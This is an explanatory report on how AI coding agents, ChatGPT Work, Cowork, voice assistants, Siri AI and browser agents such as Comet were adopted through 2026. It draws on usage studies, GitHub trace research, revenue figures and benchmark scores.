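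OpenAI had released a desktop app for Codex on 2 February. It gave the command-line agent a graphical interface, support for Skills and a way to schedule tasks. In the announcement, which Willison quotes, OpenAI said that "everything is controlled by code", so an agent that gets better at code also gets better at other knowledge work. This claim was broader than the original one for Codex, and it suited OpenAI because the company had already built a coding agent.

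In February, the Codex app and Cowork both ran on the user's computer, so they could carry out scheduled tasks only while it was awake. Moving an agent to the AI company's servers solves this, but the agent then loses direct access to the user's files. On 22 April, OpenAI introduced shared agents for teams that could keep working in the cloud after the people who set them up had gone home. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes them as "powered by Codex".

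Google took a similar path. In May it announced Gemini Spark, a personal agent for Gmail, Calendar and its other apps. According to Google's FAQ, Spark runs on a Gemini model and on Antigravity, Google's family of coding tools. Willison wasn't sure which part of Antigravity the FAQ was referring to. In late July he wrote that Spark had yet to prove itself.

### ChatGPT Work and the return of the screen

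On 9 July 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that produces work such as spreadsheets, slides and reports. ChatGPT Work brought Codex technology into ChatGPT. OpenAI also merged the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app, which kept Codex as a separate view. OpenAI had already used the name "ChatGPT Agent" for its earlier browser tool.

Willison (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, found that ChatGPT Work was two products. The local version, in the desktop app, could open files and run programs on the user's computer, and felt to him like Codex with a friendlier appearance. The cloud version, which also worked from a phone, was closer to a descendant of Code Interpreter. It could run code with internet access, keep files between conversations and publish websites. Willison asked it to find every church and building in London with a carving or picture of a pelican feeding its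 young with its own blood, a medieval Christian symbol, and to make a site about them, which lists 28.

The cloud version can also use a web browser, often by writing code. When Willison asked for the headings on his home page, it opened the page and ran a few lines of JavaScript to extract them. It didn't need to look at the page, though someone watching might have thought it was reading the screen.

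Real screen control also came back. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes Computer Use, a feature that clicks, types and moves files in desktop applications while the user does something else. Codex gained a faster version for programmers at the same time. OpenAI also began to retire Atlas, its separate AI browser, and built a browser into the ChatGPT app instead.

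Cowork had moved in the same direction. By July it ran on the web and phones as well as desktop computers, and it could keep working after the user closed the laptop. Anthropic says it opens a browser for web tasks and takes over the screen "only when it has to". Clicking is therefore a fallback for when the agent can't use files, code or a direct connection, although in 2024 many people expected it to be the main way an assistant would act.

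With these additions, coding agents could do the errands from the old predictions. Cherny said in 2026 that he now booked all his travel with Cowork. It once worked for a couple of hours and booked eight flights and five hotels. Its only mistake was a hotel that cost around $5,000 a night, which he asked it to rebook.

### Cursor becomes Grok Build

Cursor began as a code editor with AI built in, so it started much closer to Copilot than to Claude Code. Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026, according to *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. Musk's company xAI had come late to coding agents, launching its first, a terminal program named Grok Build, that May. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026) described the launch as an attempt to catch up.

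On 30 November SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build too. The terminal program kept its appearance but switched to Cursor's harness, the software around its agent, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Cursor Is Now Grok Build*. SpaceX had its own models and coding agent but decided that Cursor's harness was worth keeping. Users can still choose models from other companies, and 凤凰网 adds that the terminal version can import settings from Claude Code and continue conversations started there or in Codex. If switching becomes that easy, companies will find it harder to keep users through their harnesses.

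The app's main new feature is a window for managing agents, which no longer depends on the code editor that Cursor grew out of. SpaceX says it can handle dozens or hundreds of agents at once, and that a small team using Grok Build's agents rewrote it in weeks instead of the expected months. The company has a separate product, Grok Bot, for work other than programming.

Cursor's old suppliers now compete with its owner. OpenAI had planned to cut off Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. According to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), OpenAI later extended the deadline without announcing a new date.

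## Who uses coding agents, and for what?

In the first half of 2026, coding agents had few users compared with chatbots, but those users gave them a great deal of work. Most of it was software work, although non-developers were joining faster than developers. The most detailed evidence is the June 2026 study of Codex by Johnston and colleagues, which uses OpenAI's own records. University researchers have also searched GitHub for traces of coding agents, which provides at least one check on adoption that doesn't depend on a company's figures.

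### How OpenAI measured Codex use

The study compares three populations. Individual users have personal accounts, free or paid. Organizational users have accounts on a Business or Enterprise plan. The third population is OpenAI's staff, who work in unusually good conditions for handing tasks to an agent. They have no usage limits and know the models well, and the company ran training sessions on using Codex. Johnston and colleagues say these employees aren't typical of workers today but present them as a possible preview of other workplaces.

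The researchers used automated classifiers, which are language models with written instructions for sorting text, and didn't read people's messages themselves. One classifier labelled each request as software development, other work or personal use. The researchers then grouped users as developers, general knowledge workers or personal users by their most frequent label over 30 days.

Another classifier sorted requests by the result the user wanted, regardless of the tools Codex used. If a sales manager asks for a chart and Codex writes Python to draw it, the request should count as data analysis, not programming. For a small sample, a third classifier estimated how long each task would take an experienced person without AI.

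Johnston and colleagues checked the first classifier against the job titles of a small sample of employees. It classed more than 90 percent of engineers as developers and more than 90 percent of sales staff as knowledge workers. This suggests that it works well for clear-cut jobs, but it is weaker evidence for mixed jobs, such as a biologist who spends half the week writing analysis scripts. People like that may be common among early users.

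Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that every figure in the study comes from OpenAI, which sells Codex. The study does include some figures that may be unflattering to OpenAI, such as how few individual users had ever used Codex.

### Few users, many tokens

The first two rows below cover everyone who used ChatGPT or Codex in the 28 days before 11 June 2026. The last two cover only Codex users, over one week.

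| | Individual | Organizational | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex at least once | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Ran two or more agents at once | 36.1% | 32.6% | 89.3% |
| Used at least one skill | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

The first row measures breadth of use and the second measures depth. They differ so much because the average Codex user generates far more text than the average ChatGPT user. The figures imply a ratio of at least about 20 for individual users and about 10 for organizational users.

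The same gap appears within a single profession. In organizations where the researchers knew people's job titles, Codex generated an average of 26.8 percent of each engineer's tokens, but 88.3 percent of all engineers' tokens combined. The first figure counts every engineer equally, while heavy users dominate the second because they generate more of the tokens.

These numbers are compatible. Suppose a team has four engineers. Three use only ChatGPT and generate 10,000 tokens each, while the fourth uses only Codex and generates 230,000. Codex's share of each engineer's tokens is 0, 0, 0 and 100 percent, which averages to 25 percent. But Codex produced 230,000 of the team's 260,000 tokens, or 88 percent. Someone who sees only the 88 percent figure might think that nearly every engineer has switched to agents, when only one has.

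Lawyers show the same pattern at a lower level. Codex accounted for 1.9 percent of the average legal user's tokens but 17.6 percent of all tokens in legal roles, so a few lawyers used it heavily while most didn't use it at all.

Tokens are also an imperfect measure of work. An agent uses tokens on commands and failed scripts, while a chatbot might answer a question in two sentences. If Codex rewrites a file three times before the tests pass, all three versions count as output. The 16.5 percent figure therefore probably overstates Codex's share of the useful work, though it's hard to say by how much. It is still much better evidence of delegation than a count of users, which includes people who open Codex once to ask a question.

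About two thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never had two agents running at once during the week studied. Inside the company, 28.6 percent ran five or more at some point. The median employee's agents worked for a total of 2.5 hours on 11 June. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours a day, which is possible because the study adds up the time of agents that run in parallel.

### What people delegate

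Software work was the largest category in all three populations, but much of it wasn't writing new code. People also had Codex explain existing code, set up the environment a program needs to run in, manage repositories and check changes. These chores take up a lot of a programmer's day, and an autocomplete tool couldn't do them.

Johnston and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) by Chatterji and colleagues. It found that people asked for information or advice in nearly half of all prompts, and mostly wanted help with finding things out, learning, writing and practical problems. Programming made up a small share. Coding agents started with a minority of AI users who had a lot of work that a program could do for them.

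The tasks people gave Codex grew quickly. In December 2025, 35.4 percent of active individual users sent it at least one request that would have taken an experienced person an hour or more. By May 2026, 70.2 percent did. The share who sent at least one request that would have taken eight hours or more rose from 2.1 percent to 25.6 percent over the same period.

The eight-hour figure means that a quarter of users made at least one request for a day's work during the month, not that a quarter of all requests were that large. Someone who sends 200 requests has more chances to cross the threshold than someone who sends five, so part of the rise could come from people using Codex more often. The estimate also measures what people asked for, so a request counts whether or not Codex did the work properly.

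The sample also covered only 0.1 percent of individual accounts and excluded people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data. *How agents are transforming work* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the study, says in a footnote that the estimated task lengths should be treated as "directional rather than exact". A twelvefold rise is probably too large to come from classifier errors alone, unless those errors also changed over those months. The exact level of 25.6 percent is less certain.

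The first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work, which makes the task lengths more believable. People seem to hand over a big job first and then send corrections, as they might with a colleague.

### The growth outside programming

According to an OpenAI study, the number of non-developers using Codex grew 137-fold among individual users, 189-fold among organizational users and 12-fold among OpenAI's own staff between August 2025 and early June 2026. Growth this large is to be expected for a product that almost no office worker had heard of in August 2025. The study sets the August level to 1 and doesn't report how many people that was.

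The multiples may also overstate growth by leaving out people who quit. According to a note to the study's growth chart, the researchers labeled users by their requests in the 30 days before 11 June 2026. If they applied those labels to earlier months too, an office worker who tried Codex in 2025 and soon gave up would have no label and wouldn't appear in the starting count.

OpenAI said in its 2 June announcement that knowledge workers made up about 20 percent of Codex's more than 5 million weekly users, and that their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers. These knowledge workers mostly used Codex to make reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. The detailed labels in the study suggest a somewhat larger share of non-developers, with developers making up about 60 percent of individual users and two thirds of organizational users. The rest include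 students and people using Codex for hobbies or their own finances. OpenAI's two figures may use different definitions, but developers were the majority in both.

Some non-programmers used coding agents for programming work. At OpenAI, more than a quarter of the Codex output for workers in business functions was engineering or coding. A finance employee who needs to merge records from two systems can now have Codex write the script instead of asking an engineer or doing it by hand.

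OpenAI's staff also show how fast the switch can happen. Through August 2025, the average employee generated less than 10 percent of their tokens with Codex. By December, engineers were generating more than half of theirs with it. In legal and recruiting, Codex's share of tokens was still close to zero in January 2026, but it reached about 20 percent by early April and about 75 percent within another month. By June, it was above 85 percent for the average lawyer or recruiter.

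OpenAI's lawyers may not be a good guide to what lawyers elsewhere will do once the tools are good enough. During these months, OpenAI was trying to get people across the company to use Codex, and a recruiter there would probably find it awkward to refuse to use the company's main new product. Organizational users outside OpenAI also had access to Codex, and Johnston and colleagues take the large gap between the two groups as evidence that adoption depends on more than the model's capability. Access to the right files, employers' expectations and a way to review the results also matter.

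### User counts and revenue since June

OpenAI has published many newer user counts, though what they count has changed.

| 2026 | Weekly users | Products counted |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | 1.6 million | Codex |
| Early June | more than 5 million | Codex |
| July | more than 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| August | more than 20 million | probably both |
| Late September | more than 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

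The March figure comes from Fortune (2026), and the July figure comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026), which notes that the number covers weekly users, not paying customers. In August 新浪财经 (2026), a Chinese financial news service, reported that the head of Codex had announced 20 million active users and attributed them to Codex alone. But the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) cites internal OpenAI data, obtained by CNBC, that shows about the same number for the company's coding and work agents combined.

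The sevenfold rise from June to September doesn't mean that seven times as many people were using a coding tool. ChatGPT Work launched on 9 July, at the same time as a new model, and 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that the combined count rose from 6 million to 8 million within days. No one outside the company can tell how many of the new users came for the better model and how many came because they noticed a new feature in an app they already had. Still, all of them were giving work to a tool that developed from a coding agent, even if they didn't know it.

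The September count comes from 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), which covered OpenAI's developer conference. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's total audience at 1.2 billion weekly users, so the agents' 35 million users are about 3 percent of the total. Thirty-five million is a lot of people for a kind of product that barely existed two years earlier, but most people who say they use AI still mean chatbots.

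Anthropic's revenue shows depth of use more clearly, because Claude Code users who delegate more also tend to pay more. The AI Futures Project put Claude Code's annualised revenue (current revenue projected over a full year) at just over $500 million in early September 2025. 虎嗅网 put it at about $2.5 billion in February 2026. It passed $6 billion by the end of March, $10 billion by the end of April and $14 billion in June, nearly 30 times the September figure.

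Claude Code's growth then slowed. TickerTrends, a data-tracking firm, estimates that it grew 5.2 percent over the four weeks to 10 August, compared with 20.8 percent for Codex. 虎嗅网 attributes the slowdown to Claude Code having already reached most of the developers who were easy to win over. If that's right, further growth has to come from reluctant programmers or people in other jobs, which makes Cowork more important to Anthropic.

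### Traces on GitHub

Coding agents often leave evidence in the projects they work on. A repository may contain a file named CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for Claude Code. An agent may list itself as a co-author when it makes a commit, which is a saved set of changes. Pull requests can carry an agent's name in a label or in the name of the branch, the separate line of work that the changes came from. *Agentic Much?* compiled a list of such signs for 63 tools and searched for them in 128,018 public projects.

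They also checked samples of about 400 files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests by hand. About 1 percent or fewer were clear mistakes, so the search rarely reports an agent where none was used. But it can easily miss agent use, because users can turn off the signatures or leave the instruction files out of the repository.

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), by the same group, estimated that 15 to 19 percent of projects showed traces in mid-October 2025. *Agentic Much?* put the figure at 22 to 29 percent in February 2026, and a new run in early April gave 26 to 33 percent. Traces accumulate, so a project where someone tried an agent once and disliked it usually stays in the count. The percentages are therefore best read as the share of projects where anyone has ever used an agent, and they would keep rising for a while even if enthusiasm faded.

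The follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), found traces of agents in 72 to 76 percent of 12,794 projects that began after the end of August 2025.

The lower figure is a simple count. The researchers found agent files, or a setting that keeps such files out of the repository, in 7,680 projects. Another 1,510 had neither but had commits or pull requests with an agent's mark, which brings the total to 9,190, or 72 percent.

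The higher figure corrects for agent use that can't be identified from commits. Among the projects with agent files, where somebody was clearly using an agent, only 73 percent had identifiable agent commits. If the same proportion holds among projects without agent files, the 1,510 with identifiable agent commits imply that about 2,060 used agents. Adding the projects with agent files brings the total to 9,742, or 76 percent.

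Use was also heavier in the newer projects. Agents had visibly contributed to more than a fifth of the commits in 41 percent of the newer projects that had adopted them, compared with 21 percent of the older ones. Robbes and colleagues think the real difference is larger. The median commit with no agent signature added 10 lines of code in older projects and 29 in newer ones. They find it implausible that human programmers had suddenly become so much more productive, and suspect that agents wrote many of these commits without signing them.

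The three-quarters figure can't be generalised to all new software. To enter the sample, a project needed at least 10 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits. A project only a few months old reaches those numbers much more easily with an agent, so the filter may have favoured projects that use agents, as Robbes and colleagues acknowledge. Many of the new projects were also about AI agents themselves, with topics such as "claude-code" and "openclaw". One developer had created more repositories with agent traces than Microsoft had.

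The figures for older projects are a better guide to ordinary programming, because these projects predate most of the boom and their maintainers already had settled habits. About a year after Claude Code came out, a quarter to a third of them had traces of agent use. That is fast for any developer tool, and it supports OpenAI's picture of rapid adoption among programmers without relying on OpenAI's data. The GitHub studies don't cover companies' private code, and they can't be used to check OpenAI's claims about office workers, whose work is rarely in public repositories.

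### Does more use mean more gets done?

People can use a tool heavily without getting much out of it. *Agentic Much?* cites an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which developers worked with Cursor in early 2025. On average, AI made them 19 percent less productive, yet they believed it had sped them up. The agents were weak by current standards and the developers supervised them closely, so the experiment is weak evidence of how agents affect programmers' speed in late 2026. But it does show that experienced people can be wrong about whether a tool saves them time, so their continued use of it doesn't prove that it does.

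Even when AI speeds up individual tasks, the gains may carry over only partly to finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute this to a bottleneck in the human work that follows coding (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026, cited by Johnston and colleagues). For example, someone has to review the changes and decide whether to release them. Some of the extra code may also be for projects that nobody would have bothered with before, which could be useful to one person without ever being released.

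*Agentic Much?* describes a study by He and colleagues of open-source projects that adopted Cursor. The projects moved faster for the first two months, but their code became more complex over time and set off more warnings from automatic checkers. Complex code is usually harder to change, so the projects may later lose some of the time they saved at the start.

For programming, researchers can at least count software releases and check code automatically. The records of Codex's office users contain no equivalent, so if a lawyer discards a contract that Codex drafted and starts again, the tokens still count towards Codex's share.

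## What became of voice, screen-sharing and browser assistants?

In July 2026, Codex and ChatGPT Work together passed 10 million weekly users. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), which OpenAI published the same month, reports that more than 150 million people a week were talking to ChatGPT. Voice had therefore reached far more people than coding agents, but OpenAI's examples of its use were practising languages, telling bedtime stories and chatting during a commute, none of which is delegated work. Products meant to act for their users were less successful. ChatGPT Agent, the best documented of them, lost most of its users within months.

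### Voice

ChatGPT could already talk before OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o in May 2024, but it used three models in sequence. The first transcribed the user's speech, the second wrote a reply and the third read it aloud. This was slow, and the second model received only the transcript, which left out details such as tone of voice. Advanced Voice Mode, which reached most paying users that September, handled sound within a single model. Replies came faster, but the model still waited for silence before answering, so a pause for thought or background noise could make it interrupt.

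ChatGPT's voice mode also fell behind the rest of the product. It ran on a model from the GPT-4o era until July 2026, by which time people who typed had been given several newer models (Willison, 2026). For nearly two years, a hard question asked aloud was likely to get a worse answer than the same question typed.

In January 2026, relatively few ChatGPT users were choosing voice, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI plans new voice model in early 2026, audio-based hardware in 2027* (2026). PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* put ChatGPT's total audience at almost 1 billion a week in late July, so the 150 million people who spoke to it were about 15 percent of its users.

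The share who held spoken conversations was lower, because OpenAI's figure includes Dictation, which only types out what the user says. The figure also counts people, not how long they talk, and OpenAI hasn't said what share of ChatGPT messages are spoken.

The new model, GPT-Live, can listen while it speaks. It chooses many times a second whether to talk, wait, interrupt or call a tool. It passes difficult questions to a stronger text model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and keeps the conversation going until the result comes back. Voice usually costs more to run than text, but OpenAI said costs had fallen enough to offer GPT-Live to free users, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026).

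Passing work to another model also let OpenAI connect voice to Codex, its coding agent. On 23 July, the company brought the new voice mode to its desktop app, where it works with Codex. *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company's example, in which someone planning a work trip asks ChatGPT to check the calendar for conflicts, look through the inbox for flight changes and prepare notes for meetings, then makes coffee while agents do the work. In September, OpenAI offered the same arrangement to developers of other apps (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026).

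This is close to the assistant of the 2024 demonstrations. Atty Eleti, who leads the voice product, told Axios that voice could become "kind of the primary interface to computing". Even if he's right, voice would replace only the user's typing, and the agent could still do the job by running commands. It's not clear how many people already use it this way.

Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of Alexa built on language models, in February 2025. It can book services and order deliveries through connections to other companies. Çelebi (2025) reported in *Alexa+ now talks to over one million users* that Alexa+ had passed a million users by June, when Amazon was still letting people in gradually. The number is probably far higher in late 2026.

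Amazon's later figures are mostly about shopping. Modern Retail's *Amazon says customers make three times more purchases using Alexa+* (2026) compares Alexa+ with the original Alexa, but purchases could triple and still be rare. Amazon's figure of more than 350 million people in 12 months is for Alexa for Shopping, which Retail Dive (2026) describes as the replacement for Amazon's Rufus shopping assistant, so it is not a count of people talking to Alexa through a home speaker.

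### Cameras and shared screens

Google demonstrated Project Astra in May 2024 and brought it to the public mainly through Gemini Live, the voice mode of its Gemini app. Gemini Live came out in August 2024, and Google added camera and screen sharing the following spring. A user can point a phone at a broken appliance, or share a page of settings, and ask about it. Microsoft's Copilot Vision does something similar with browser pages and Windows apps. It can highlight the button the user needs, but the user has to click it.

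There are no public usage figures for Astra's features or Copilot Vision, and the only clues about demand are indirect. OpenAI added live video and screen sharing to ChatGPT in December 2024. Its new voice mode, GPT-Live, launched 19 months later without either feature, and people who wanted them had to switch back to an older version. OpenAI said it hoped to add both to GPT-Live soon.

A company wouldn't normally ship a major upgrade without a feature that most of its users relied on, so this suggests that not many people were sharing their screens. But the evidence is weak, because a model that listens and speaks at the same time may be harder to combine with video.

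### Siri, two years late

Apple announced a screen-aware Siri twice. It first showed the assistant in June 2024, then postponed it in March 2025. It introduced "Siri AI" on 8 June 2026 (Apple, 2026) and released it to the public on 14 September with iOS 27, still as a beta. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) calls the overhaul "oft delayed" and says Apple used Google's Gemini models in training it.

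The released version does much of what Apple had promised. If a friend texts about a potluck, the user can ask Siri what to bring and have it add a recipe to the Notes app. Siri can also find a hotel confirmation number in an old email, or edit a set of photos and share them. With the camera open, it can split a restaurant bill. These actions are short, and the user asks for them one at a time.

Siri AI's availability was limited at first. It needs at least an iPhone 15 Pro, it launched in English, and Apple held it back in China. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) announced that it would also be delayed on iPhones and iPads in the EU, but not on Macs.

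Siri handles more than 2.5 billion requests a day, according to AppleInsider's *Over 2.5 billion daily Siri requests put Apple's AI overhaul in perspective* (2026). Apple has just over 2.5 billion active devices, so this is about one request per device per day. The figure covers every kind of Siri request, including timers and phone calls on devices that can't run the new version, Siri AI, so it doesn't show how many people use that version. Apple seems to expect some people to use Siri AI a lot, since heavy users will be able to buy extra capacity, according to Rijo's *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%* (2026).

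John Ternus, Apple's chief executive since September, told analysts in November that Siri was "primarily request-based today" when they asked about newer consumer agents, such as Meta's Muse, that can shop or check bank statements on their own. *Apple’s new CEO sees early wins, but the honeymoon is over* (Herrera, 2026) describes reviews of Siri AI as mixed and places it well behind both those agents and the leading chatbots. Ternus said Apple had built Siri to do much more over time, but for now it is still the assistant of 2024, and the market has started to expect agents that act on their own.

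### Pins, glasses and speakers

Two startups tried to sell the assistant as a separate device. Humane's AI Pin, a $699 badge with a camera and microphone, went on sale in April 2024. Less than a year later, HP bought most of the company's assets for $116 million, and Humane switched off the service that made the pins work. The Rabbit R1, a $199 handheld, came out the same spring. Its maker promised that it would learn to operate apps for its owner, but at launch it worked with only a few services, including Spotify and Uber. There are no reliable counts of regular users for either device.

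Smart glasses have done much better. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Ray-Ban glasses with Meta, sold about 2 million pairs of AI glasses in 2023 and 2024 combined and more than 7 million in 2025. But people have good reasons to buy the glasses besides the assistant. They take photos, play music and, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Rebuilds Around Audio in Push Toward Voice-First AI*, help wearers hear in noisy places. It is not known how often wearers ask Meta's AI about what they are looking at.

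OpenAI is planning its own device, a portable smart speaker with no screen that depends entirely on GPT-Live, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*. OpenAI reportedly meant to show it by the end of 2026 and sell it in early 2027.

### Agents that click

Computer-use agents came closest to what people had expected in 2024. Anthropic was the first large AI company to release computer use, as a beta for developers in October 2024. Customers had to build their own products around it, and Anthropic didn't report how many did. OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 to subscribers paying $200 a month. In July, it combined Operator with Deep Research to make ChatGPT Agent, which most paying users could try.

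The Information reported that ChatGPT Agent peaked around its launch at 4 million weekly users among paying ChatGPT users, or about 11 percent of them. A few months later it had fewer than 1 million. One of OpenAI's internal goals had been for 10 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the agent, which would be about 68 million people if the goal included free users. OpenAI also halved its forecast for 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion.

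By number of users, a browser agent was the first AI agent to become popular, which complicates the claim that coding agents came first. At its peak, ChatGPT Agent had more than twice the 1.6 million weekly users that Codex had eight months later, in March 2026. But ChatGPT Agent didn't stay popular, while Codex started smaller and kept growing, and its users gave it longer and longer jobs.

A source told The Information that people weren't sure what to use a general-purpose browser agent for. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that some didn't know it existed, and that problems with speed, reliability and security contributed to the decline. The Decoder also blames the name, because ChatGPT could already browse the web and run code in its other modes, so users couldn't tell from the word "Agent" what was different about this one.

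*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a user study of Operator and Manus, found similar confusion. None of the participants had used an AI agent before, and many were unsure what the agents could do, how detailed their instructions should be, or what they should do while the agent worked. Most still praised the agents, even when tasks failed. Enthusiasm in a first session seems to be a poor guide to whether someone will come back, which fits the way ChatGPT Agent's numbers rose and fell.

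OpenAI then tried narrower tools, such as Shopping Research, which recommends products, and in October 2025 it released Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* described an "agent mode" that worked in the user's own tabs. When Ars Technica tested agent mode, automated tasks tended to stop after a few minutes, according to its 2026 article *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you*. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026, and its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directed Atlas users to ChatGPT and Codex.

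OpenAI's browser agent therefore became a feature of a product built on its coding agent. The closure was partly due to OpenAI's wider effort to cut products and concentrate on productivity. It had also recently shut its video app, Sora (The Next Web, 2026).

Other companies kept working on browser agents. *FP-Agent*, a 2026 study of how websites can recognise browsing agents, tested Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Manus, which Meta now owns, alongside OpenAI's two agents. It left out Google's Project Mariner because it was still in beta and couldn't complete the tasks.

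### How people used Comet

Perplexity, an AI search company, released the Comet browser on 9 July 2025. Its assistant can take control of the browser to send an email or buy something. Once started, Comet carries on by itself, whereas ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026).

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) has the best evidence on what ordinary users do with such an agent. It studied Comet's desktop users up to 22 October 2025, millions of people who had made hundreds of millions of queries. Both totals cover ordinary questions as well as agentic use. The researchers counted a query as "agentic" only if the assistant controlled the browser or acted on another application, such as a calendar. Searching the web or running code didn't count. Some of the actions went through APIs, so the study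 doesn't only measure agents clicking through web pages.

Personal use accounted for 55 percent of agentic queries, work for 30 percent and education for 16 percent. The largest topic was productivity, which includes tasks such as editing documents and managing accounts or email, at 36 percent of queries. Learning and research made up 21 percent, media 16 percent and shopping 10 percent. The most common single task was help with course exercises, at 9 percent. Much of this was probably students getting the browser to do their homework.

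Travel, the standard example in many demonstrations, made up less than 10 percent of queries, and its share fell over time. People who started with travel or entertainment tended to move on to work, study or job hunting. Shopping for goods was more common, at 9 percent, so Kokotajlo's imagined request for a USB stick was fairly typical.

Programmers were early users of Comet too. Software engineers were the largest single occupation, making up 14 percent of agent users and 15 percent of agentic queries. But most of the use came from other people, whereas developers were a clear majority of Codex users as late as June 2026. Comet's use shows some demand for a general agent outside programming in 2025, even if the products weren't yet good enough to sustain it.

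Perplexity let people in at three main stages, and the earliest users seem to have been far keener than the rest.

| Access began | Share of Comet users | Share of agent users | Share of agentic queries | Days in study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 4.3% | 7.7% | 18.9% | 106 |
| 13 August | 28.3% | 38.1% | 48.5% | 71 |
| 2 October | 67.4% | 54.2% | 32.7% | 21 |

The July group made 4.4 times as many agentic queries as its share of users would suggest, and the October group made about half as many as its share would suggest. The average July user therefore made about nine times as many queries as the average October user, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that early adopters drive use. But the July group also had five times as many days to make queries as the October group. Per available day, the average July user made a little under twice as many queries as the average October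 user, and the August and October groups were almost equal.

This correction is rough, because not everyone began on the first day they could, and new users may have been trying out a novelty. Still, with the correction, the later users look much less reluctant than the ninefold figure suggests. A better test would be whether the October users were still using the agent in January, but the study ended too early to check.

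Perplexity employees and one Harvard researcher wrote the study using the company's data, which is a conflict of interest. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* raises the same problem with a follow-up by an overlapping group, which found that Perplexity's newer, paid agent outperformed its free assistant. The conflict matters less for the breakdown of topics, since Perplexity had little to gain from showing that its agent did people's coursework.

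### Newport's argument, a year later

Newport's article on why AI didn't "join the workforce" was partly a response to OpenAI's promises. In early 2025 Kevin Weil, then the company's chief product officer, said ChatGPT would go from being very smart to "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, forecast a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Newport concluded that none of this had happened and that nobody knew how to build the promised digital employees.

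Newport drew support from two people with rather different views. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, told him that companies were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools" and that the technology would never deliver. Karpathy thought the industry had overpredicted, but he expected a "Decade of the Agent", so his disagreement with the industry was about timing. Newport treats Karpathy as implicitly agreeing with Marcus, which seems a stretch.

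Newport was right about browser agents in 2025. The fall in ChatGPT Agent's users supports his view better than his own example of the drop-down menu, because it reflects the judgement of millions of people rather than a single incident. His account of coding agents is less convincing. He writes that Claude Code and Codex had become good at programming "in previous years", but both came out during 2025. By treating the year's most successful agents as earlier progress, he made 2025 look worse for agents than it was.

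His claim that other kinds of work had no equivalent of Claude Code went out of date the same month, when Cowork appeared. Office workers soon took up Codex as well. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its finance staff had cut the time they spent on month-end accounts and forecasting from days to hours, and that a marketing manager at the software company Zapier had built a system to review thousands of sales leads a month. Weil's example of booking hotel rooms also came true, about a year late, when Cherny got Cowork to arrange his travel.

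The user stories come from a launch announcement, so OpenAI chose them to promote its product. The Next Web raised a more serious doubt, questioning whether the 10 million weekly users would return once the novelty of a new model wore off. ChatGPT Agent had also looked successful in its first weeks, but its numbers were falling within a few months. The combined count for Codex and ChatGPT Work, by contrast, had more than tripled by late September. New users can hide the loss of old ones, so this growth doesn't prove that individual users stayed, but a product that most people quickly abandoned would struggle to grow for that long.

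Newport's scepticism still holds for the quality of the work. Zhu and Cai reviewed research up to the end of August 2026 and found much better evidence that agents had gained new ways to act than that they could finish jobs reliably. Browser agents in particular remained weak on long tasks. Comet completed only 6 percent of the tasks in *CAP* (2026), a benchmark of errands across several websites that took people 16 minutes on average.

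## How far did multimodal skills lag behind coding on tests?

Comet's 6 percent on web errands is hard to compare with a score on a coding test because the tasks differ in difficulty. In spring 2024, the early coding agent SWE-agent solved 12.5 percent of the software issues in SWE-bench, according to Zhu and Cai. That same spring, *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported that the best model tested completed 12.2 percent of the benchmark's desktop tasks. The scores are close, but the median OSWorld task took people less than two minutes, and fixing an issue in someone else's code usually takes far longer.

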